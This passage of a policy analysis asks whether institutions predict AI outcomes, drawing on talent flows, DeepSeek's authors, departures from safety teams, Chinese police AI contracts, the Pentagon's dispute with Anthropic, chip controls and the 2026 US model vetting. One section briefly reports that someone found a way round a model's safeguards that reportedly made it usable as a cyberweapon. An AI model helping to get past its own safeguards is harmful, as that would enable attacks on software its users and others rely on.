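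The flows are also small compared with the number of people already in the United States. Zeki counted 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors there in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, which came second. If the flow figures are monthly, migration was adding about 1.8% a year to that number at the peak and about 0.1% in 2025. One year of low inflow changes little, though a decade of it would matter a great deal. Zeki doesn't count people in China, so its data can't show how the United States and China compare.

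In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, and in September President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that recent policies aimed at China have narrowed the openness that gave America its advantage. But the decline began earlier. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. If the 80% fall refers to net flow, net flow had already dropped to about 130 in 2024, so the new visa rules can explain only about a third of the fall since 2022.

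China has restricted movement more directly. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Some executives' spouses and children now need permission too. In September the government introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

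These limits resemble a non-compete clause for a whole country, and Michigan's experience suggests they could backfire. Marx and Fleming report that after 1985 more inventors left Michigan for states that didn't enforce non-competes, and that the most productive were especially likely to go. Bloomberg similarly expects ambitious Chinese specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate.

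### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many Americans in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind the company's first five major papers, using a public catalogue that links authors to institutions. The Hoover Institution published their update, which covers seven papers, in June 2026.

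| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 authors with American ties in the original study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. DeepSeek therefore seems to have relied mostly on people who trained in China. The returning researchers may still have had an influence out of proportion to their number, since the 80 in the update averaged 4,108 citations and could have taught their colleagues.

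The American institutions in the original study include Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer centre, which suggests that the catalogue sometimes confused people with the same name. Such mistakes would exaggerate both foreign ties and citations. Some authors labelled data or worked on the business side, so not all of them are researchers in the usual sense.

A study of how well America keeps the researchers it trains would have to start with everyone who trained there. The update instead studies the staff of a Chinese company, who mostly live in China. It finds that 70.3% of the authors who had worked or studied abroad ended up in China, and treats this as evidence that America fails to keep the people it trains. But suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay, and the other 100 go home to join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek would find that all 100 had returned,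 even though 90% of the original group had stayed in America.

### Talent or compute?

Chinese models have come close to American ones. Stanford HAI (2026) says that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it used an estimate that put the gap at about seven months.

Talent flows did not predict who would catch up. In 2022 the United States attracted AI talent faster than in any other recent year, so a forecaster who relied on net flow would have expected its lead to grow. The number of people training in China would probably have been a better guide, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

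Compute correctly predicts which country leads, but probably not by how much. The *AI Index* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If capability depended only on compute and every lab's compute grew at this rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 23 months behind. A lab seven months behind would have about half the leader's compute.

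Nobody outside the labs knows the true ratio of American to Chinese compute, because the leading American companies no longer say how much they use. American models seem to use more than Chinese ones, and the United States has over ten times as many data centres as any other country, though data centres vary greatly in size. If Chinese labs have much less than half as much compute as American ones, something else is keeping them close. That could be skilled staff, but also published methods or training on the output of American models.

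Compute looks like the better predictor of who leads, but a large domestic supply of researchers may help explain why the follower is closer than its compute implies. With only two countries to compare, we can't tell how much closer. Compute also depends on institutions, since American chip controls limit how much of it Chinese labs can buy.

### Departures from safety teams

The evidence on whether departures foretell weaker safety practice consists mainly of a few famous cases.

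| Departure | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and others leave OpenAI and found Anthropic, 2020–21 | OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages because of possible misuse | OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4, used outside testers and published a system card in 2023 |
| Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever leave OpenAI, May 2024 | Employees said OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week | By April 2025 some testers had days instead of months, and GPT-4.1 came out without a system card |
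| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic still had its firm pledge to pause | Anthropic replaced the pledge later that month |
| No prominent departure from Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Google usually published a report on a new model's safety | Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about three weeks before its report |

The departures of 2020–21 would have been a false alarm, at least for the next two years. OpenAI also hired safety researchers in that period, including Leike in 2021, so a forecaster should count arrivals as well as departures, as they would for a country. Tracking departures would also have missed the decline in Google's disclosure, which no well-known resignation preceded.

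Leike's resignation looks most like a real warning. He led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. The company denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, and later said that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model.

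Leike said, though, that he left because practice had already changed, so his departure can't fully explain what followed. It was still useful to a forecaster. The Washington Post reported the rushed GPT-4o tests in July 2024, two months after he left, so anyone who took his resignation seriously would have suspected a problem before the details came out. Sharma's resignation gave at most about two weeks' warning of Anthropic's new policy, and in his public letter he wrote only in general terms about how hard it is to act on one's values. Anthropic must have been working on the policy well before he resigned.

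Departures may therefore be better evidence of a change that has already happened inside a lab than of one still to come. To check whether departures follow or precede such changes, researchers would need the dates of internal decisions, which labs rarely publish.

Most people who leave also don't appear in the public record. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he resigned that April. He later estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had shrunk from about 30 to about 16, and most of those who left had said little in public. Public criticism could have increased after OpenAI dropped the agreements even if its safety practice had not changed.

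Even an accurate list of departures might not improve a forecast much, because people leave large labs all the time, often for better pay or to start a company. Suppose a lab weakens its safety practice in 30% of half-years, and a well-known safety researcher leaves shortly before 60% of those half-years and 40% of the others. A departure would then raise the chance of weaker practice from 30% to only 39%.

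A more useful measure would compare the rate at which safety staff leave a lab with the rate for its other researchers. This would remove the effect of causes common to both groups, such as a rival's hiring campaign, much as the Michigan study removed national trends. Researchers could estimate both rates from the author lists of papers and system cards, then check whether the lab's next model had a shorter test period or a later system card. They would need to record dismissals separately, including OpenAI's in October 2026, because people who are dismissed didn't choose to leave as a warning.

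## Do ties between states and AI companies predict what gets built and released?

Governments buy from AI companies, share data with them, control their exports and listen to their lobbyists. If these ties predict outcomes, someone who knows what a government wants from AI should be able to forecast which products appear and who uses them. The best measurements come from facial recognition in China, where the police are a major customer.

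### Unrest, police contracts and new software

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of Chinese records: 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020, almost three million government purchasing contracts, and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies registered with a ministry. They first tested whether police forces buy more AI after local unrest. In simplified form, their model is

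A(i, t + 1) = βU(i, t) + a(i) + g(t) + controls

Here U is the amount of unrest in prefecture i (an administrative area below the province) in one quarter, and A is the number of facial-recognition contracts its police sign in the next. The term a(i) removes lasting differences between prefectures, and g(t) removes changes they all share. The estimate of β is about 0.20, so one standard deviation more unrest is followed by 0.20 standard deviations more contracts. In this sample, about 18 more incidents in a quarter are followed by about 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

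Purchases rose mostly in the quarter after the unrest and were only slightly higher beforehand, so the police don't seem to have been stocking up already. A local economic shock, for example, could still cause both unrest and extra spending, so the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. A storm can keep protesters at home, or bring them out if it causes hardship, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest, allowing for whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect of unrest predicted this way was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was only 0.24.

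The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

*AI-tocracy* also reports that within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals in the whole industry. Contracts from other public bodies in prefectures with similar unrest had a smaller effect, so the general benefits of working for the government can't explain the whole increase.

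Access to data is one likely reason. A company that runs facial recognition for the police can train its software on their street video, then use the improved software in a product for shops. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) isolated this effect by comparing companies with police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras to companies with police contracts in prefectures with few. As in the Michigan study of non-competes, the estimate is how much more one group changed than the other. Both groups gained a police customer, so the difference should reflect the additional data.

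Contracts from camera-rich prefectures led firms to produce about 2 more commercial products over three years than contracts from prefectures with fewer cameras. The two groups of firms had produced software at similar rates before their contracts. The researchers tested whether money, reputation, access to new markets or connections with local officials could explain the difference, and concluded that they could not.

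These studies are better at showing causes than at making forecasts. In a simple regression, a coefficient of 0.20 between standardised variables would explain 4% of the variation in police purchases, and neither study's main estimates forecast data held back from the model. The political motive also seems to matter less for companies than for the police. Contracts that followed unrest increased commercial software output at least as much as police contracts in calmer places did, so someone forecasting a company's output could use its contracts and the number of local cameras without data on protests.

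### Do the results apply to general-purpose models?

The findings apply best to products that need data only a government has, such as street video, tax records or the patient files of a national health service. They apply less well to language models, which learn largely from text that companies can collect or buy. A government contract also may not give a company much data. For example, Anthropic cannot see what the American military types into Claude, although the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies provide for sharing some information.

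Government money also matters less to the largest labs than to a small facial-recognition company, which might depend on its local police force for most of its income. A two-year contract worth $200 million would bring in $100 million a year, or 0.5% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue OpenAI had reached by late 2025.

The Chinese studies count registered products and major upgrades, most of which are small inventions, as Beraja and his co-authors acknowledge. Twenty new versions of a shop camera system would add more to this count than a single breakthrough, so we can't tell from the results whether state contracts would speed up progress in the most capable models.

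### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government's ties with AI companies have been less predictable. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototype AI tools for the armed forces. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each agreement was worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

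According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

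On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

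OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and the papers Biddle obtained include a contract for using OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

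Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Blocked the measures temporarily | Refused to suspend the label |
| 27 August | Ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | No ruling |
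| 25 September | No ruling | Upheld the label by two votes to one |
| 13 October | No ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California district court noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

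In October, 17 former officials from both parties warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). A request for the full court to rehear the case was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to accept it because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The label that the appeals court upheld remains in force until the full court accepts the request.

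### Did close ties predict cooperation?

Contract value would not have helped predict this dispute, since all four companies had agreements with the same maximum value. How closely each company worked with the military would probably have been a worse predictor. Anthropic was so well established that the Pentagon relied solely on its model, as Michael later admitted, yet it was the company the Pentagon expelled.

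Williamson's theory of contracts fits better. A buyer that depends on one supplier is vulnerable if the two disagree, and it will look for ways to reduce that risk. Michael drew the same lesson, telling reporters that the Pentagon's first priority was to have several models. But dependence would not have caused a break if the Pentagon and Anthropic had agreed on how the military could use Claude.

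On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, while Anthropic's usage policy still had its two restrictions. Anyone who compared the two documents could have expected a serious conflict, but its form was much harder to predict. Three days before the break, Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

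A useful dataset would also record ties agency by agency, because a single score for Anthropic's relationship with "the state" would be too simple. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on it. Even agency-level records might be too coarse, since the National Security Agency is itself part of the Pentagon.

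Political donations are another possible predictor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political group in 2025, and in his memo Amodei attributed Anthropic's treatment partly to its failure to support Trump. But Elon Musk's company xAI received its Pentagon contract in July 2025, the month after he quarrelled publicly with the president. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for what it said in public, which donation records would not show.

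Once the government had issued its order, the deadline predicted deployment fairly well. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. By 10 September they had moved about 90% of classified work to other models and expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A forecast based on the official date would have been about a month early, compared with 16 months for the EU's high-risk AI rules. The Pentagon could replace a supplier by giving orders, while the EU needed standards bodies and 27 governments to act.

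Court rulings would have been a poor predictor of the military's use of Claude. The California court had blocked some of the measures since March, but it never required the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic, so the military kept moving away from Claude.

Institutions also affected how useful AI was to people who had access to it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could equal four hours on government computers. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform didn't let the official build AI agents or connect the models to email. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference would be hard to explain by the gap in capability between leading models.

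The effect on safety is harder to judge. Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though it expected the measures against it to cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took full effect. But the restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see how the military used Claude. Outsiders can see which companies accept which terms, but not whether switching suppliers changed what the military does with AI.

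### Chip controls and a rival's release schedule

A government's buying decisions mostly affect which models it uses. Export controls could affect how capable a rival country's models become, because training them requires large numbers of advanced chips. Export controls are therefore one of the few institutional factors that might predict capability.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

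The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The report relies on unnamed sources, and a licensing rule may not cut off all access.

Even if the forecast is right and releases become less frequent, Moonshot could be progressing as fast as before or more slowly. Suppose it now releases a major model every six months and switches to one a year. The average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. If each model were still as good as it would have been on that date under the old schedule, users would be only about three months further behind on average. But if Moonshot needed a year to make the same advance it now makes in six months, it would fall another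 six months behind every year. A forecaster can't distinguish these cases by release dates alone, and should also record how each model compares with the best American one on the day it comes out.

Researchers could test whether the rule causes a delay by comparing Chinese labs that rented many chips abroad with those that mostly used chips in China. If only the first group slows down, the rule is a likely cause. If both do, something else may be the cause, such as the American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's output). Researchers would need to know where each lab trained its models, which labs have good reason to keep secret.

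Export controls on chips have been hard to forecast. In April 2025 the American government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. The rule on remote access then moved policy back towards restriction. A forecast made in April 2025 that assumed chip policy would stay the same for years, as agency staffing and company charters may, would have been wrong within months. The revenue shares also gave the government a financial interest in the exports it was supposed to restrict.

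### Does a company's stake predict the rules it supports?

The simplest theory of lobbying is that companies support rules that make them money and oppose rules that cost them money. It explains lobbying over chip controls well, but not lobbying over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models.

| Proposal | Company or owner | Financial stake | Position |
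|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Nvidia | Would lose sales | Opposed |
| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Anthropic | Competes with Chinese labs | In favour |
| Priority for American buyers of advanced chips | Microsoft | Buys large numbers of chips | In favour |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI and Meta | Would have to comply | Opposed |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Would have to comply | Said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs |
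| SB 1047 | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Would have to comply | In favour |

The theory is right about all three chip positions but wrong about Anthropic's and Musk's positions on SB 1047. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often the theory is right in general.

If we choose a company's stake after we know its position, the theory can explain any position, so it predicts nothing. For example, we could make the theory fit by pointing out that Anthropic already did much of the testing the bill would have required, so the law might have cost its rivals more, or that Musk had a long-running feud with OpenAI. Researchers who study lobbying could avoid this problem by stating their predictions in advance, as Williamson did.

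A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress provides a more detailed test. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

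Each of these provisions would help Anthropic. A company that sells nationwide saves money if it has fewer state laws to follow. The requirement to go to court would be especially valuable to Anthropic because the Pentagon had blacklisted it without a hearing and it had to withdraw two models in June on the government's orders. A forecaster who knew only this history might have predicted the court requirement.

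The theory does less to explain why Anthropic would propose any law that restricts it. Perhaps the company sincerely wants some regulation. It may also expect Congress to pass something and prefer a milder law to the stronger bill already before Congress. If that bill failed, a company that only wanted to avoid it would lose interest in its own draft, while one that wanted regulation would keep pushing. Anthropic's lobbying after such a defeat would therefore be better evidence of its motives than the draft is.

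The AI industry is similarly divided in its political spending, with its members funding opposing campaigns rather than acting as one lobby. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national AI law over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

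Lobbying spending also may not reliably predict who wins. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies and investors wanted federal law to override the states. That December Trump gave them part of what they wanted by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A forecast of lobbying success therefore has to specify which part of the government will decide.

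Congress may soon provide another test. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that in early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. Researchers could write down now what each large chip seller, chip buyer and AI lab stands to gain or lose from the controls, predict its position from that alone, and check the predictions against its lobbying disclosures.

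## What happens when capability changes the institutions?

In January 2026 the American government opposed any mandatory review of AI models before release. By early July it had forced one company to withdraw two models and had decided when another company could fully release one of its own. If better AI caused this change, institutions depend partly on capability, and a forecaster can't treat them as an independent predictor.

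In a hypothetical case, a jump in capability would raise AI use by 10 percentage points under fixed rules, but it also alarms governments into adding restrictions that lower use by 4 points. Someone who had watched several such jumps would forecast the net rise of 6 points from capability alone, without knowing about the restrictions. Institutional data would improve the forecast only if governments reacted differently from one another or from how they had reacted before.

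### The American turn of 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results. That July he published an action plan for winning the "AI race" and signed three accompanying orders on "woke" AI in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI (Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises them). In December he signed another order, against state AI laws.

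The first restriction of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and explained in the system card that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix such flaws first.

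By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Trump postponed signing an order that month because he worried it would weaken America's technological lead, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports. He signed a milder version on 2 June. The draft had let developers give the government access to models up to 90 days before other trusted partners, and the final order cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the arrangement is voluntary and cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

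Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day. Meanwhile OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

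In a much milder next step on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

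### Two forecasts from January

The table reconstructs what two hypothetical forecasters might have predicted in January 2026, one who knew only the institutions and one who had only a trend line for capability. Nobody published such a pair of forecasts, and hindsight may have made either forecaster look more accurate than they would have been.

| Event in 2026 | Forecast from institutions | Forecast from a trend line |
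|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Possible, given its written safety policy | More likely as hacking ability grows, but at no particular lab |
| Government arranges early access to new models | Unlikely | None |
| Government forces the withdrawal of a model | Very unlikely | None |
| Companies promise the White House to police themselves | Fairly likely | None |

A base rate gives a rough figure for the third row. In the 38 months from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to January 2026, no federal order had taken a general-purpose AI model off the market. For an event that hasn't happened in n months, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of at least one in the next k months at k/(n + k + 1). For the five months from February through June, that gives 5/44, or about 11%. The administration's hostility to regulation would have been a reason for a lower estimate.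 According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), companies with a great deal of money at stake expected a hands-off government, and the change surprised them.

A forecaster using capability trends could have expected models to become dangerous hackers, since scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, had already risen much faster in 2025 than most people predicted. That warning would have been valuable. But to predict a government letter, the forecaster would also have had to assume something about how officials respond to danger, which capability trends don't measure.

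The institutional forecast goes wrong mainly if it relies on what officials said they wanted, because their legal powers and recent habits pointed the other way. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that in 2025 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia the same kind of letter about chips that it later sent Anthropic. Even the July 2025 action plan, which aimed to remove red tape, called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks. A forecaster who gave these facts more weight than speeches might have raised the 11% instead of lowering it.

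One commentator made roughly this kind of forecast in June. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he recalls arguing, when Trump signed the order, that the "voluntary" programme would in practice be an involuntary licensing system. By 26 June he judged that he had been right. This was his own assessment, and he made the prediction after Mythos had changed the politics, but he based it on how he expected officials to use the order rather than taking its text at face value.

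### Did capability set the timing?

The two forecasts could both be right if capability determined when the government acted and existing powers determined how. The timing seems to fit, since Trump's government spent more than a year dismantling its predecessor's safety rules, then reversed direction within weeks of the Mythos announcement, with the same president and no new law. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to models that could find security flaws extraordinarily quickly.

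Other evidence weakens the link between capability and institutional change. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites one source who said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by government was already being developed before Mythos came out. The president's doubts also delayed the June order. The letter of 12 June followed a report that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this made the model usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

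OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the hardest case to explain by capability alone. It matched the abilities of Mythos Preview by May, according to Axios, yet it stayed on sale throughout June, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The government's quarrel with Anthropic over military use may explain the difference, as may the specific report about Fable, but capability does not. Capability also doesn't explain why access returned after 18 days, when the models were as capable as before.

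More accurately, governments act when capability crosses a threshold that institutions set. The Biden administration demanded test results in 2023, when models were far weaker. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the new review closely resembles the old one, except that it is voluntary. Trump signed the new order 498 days after revoking the old one. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, the length of task that models could complete grew about 14-fold in that period.

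A government willing to tolerate models 14 times as capable acted only 16 months later. If a trend is this fast, even large differences in political caution may shift a reaction by months rather than decades. The figure is only illustrative, because hacking ability may not follow METR's time horizon closely. But it suggests that forecasters should put more effort into the trend when predicting when governments will act, and more into the threshold when predicting which government will act first.

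### Why an export law?

No American law gave officials the power to license AI models, so they used export control law. Rozenshtein (2026) explains how that law works in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. It covers intangible technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An agency must normally publish a new rule and take comments, but an "is informed" letter lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence, starting immediately.

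Existing export law was a poor fit for the letter. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from everywhere. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives only the model's answers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

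A Biden-era rule would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the list of controlled exports. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. This deregulation did not prevent officials from intervening a year later, but it removed what might have been a clearer legal basis for controlling models, so they improvised with a vaguer one.

Existing powers explain the letter to Anthropic better than they explain what happened to OpenAI, which received only a request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. If so, using a doubtful power once was enough to make a voluntary system work like a compulsory one. Conner's organisation criticises the administration, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons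 to cooperate. But the Foundation for American Innovation's commentator, who did not want stricter rules, reached much the same conclusion.

Because of their legal form, the controls also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so they could have interrupted research as well as sales. This is relevant to the argument that institutions have little effect on AI used inside a lab, because it shows that a government can restrict internal use if it is willing to. However, the delay was only 18 days, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would grow by only about 12% in that period.

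### Europe moved the other way

More capable AI doesn't always lead to stricter rules. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, five months before Mythos, and the postponed rules cover matters such as hiring and education, which a model that finds software flaws hardly affects. So although the delay doesn't show that Europe ignored the danger, it does show that a law already moving through a legislature may proceed regardless of news about capability.

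The EU had less need to improvise because its powers over general-purpose models were due to take effect in August, and it negotiated until then. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) reports that officials contacted Anthropic about testing European banks for weaknesses. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement giving it access to Mythos. Eleven days later, an American letter cut off Fable's customers in Europe and everywhere else. A forecast of AI use in France based only on French and European institutions would have missed this change, the most abrupt of the summer.

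### Sudden events and turning points

For decades, political scientists have studied how shocks change policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland analysed "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare, and either cause harm or reveal that worse harm is possible. The public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. His cases included earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that such events change the political agenda most when an organised group is ready to use them to argue for a particular policy. For example, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law after more than a decade of deadlock.

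Mythos fits most of this definition, though it revealed possible harm without causing a disaster, and Anthropic chose when to announce it. The theory also helps explain why the June order resembled the one Trump had revoked, since officials needed a policy quickly and that one was available. A forecaster can't predict the date of the next focusing event, but could keep a list of draft proposals, their supporters, and the existing powers that would be enough to carry them out.

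A related idea is the critical juncture, which Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined in 2007 as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Rules and habits ordinarily limit what any official can do. During a juncture those limits loosen, and slow-moving variables such as staffing become less useful for forecasting. Transformer's account of June 2026 fits this description. The White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, Sacks and several business leaders competed to influence the president, and two of them pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access to the models.

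It is too early to call June 2026 a critical juncture, because the term also implies that the choices last. The Accord's reliance on self-policing looks more like the policy of 2025 than like the letter of 12 June. If the next president continues pre-release model reviews, the summer of 2026 will look like a turning point. Otherwise, it will have been a brief interruption, and the institutional forecast from January will have been less wrong than it seemed in June.

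### Old relationships under new rules

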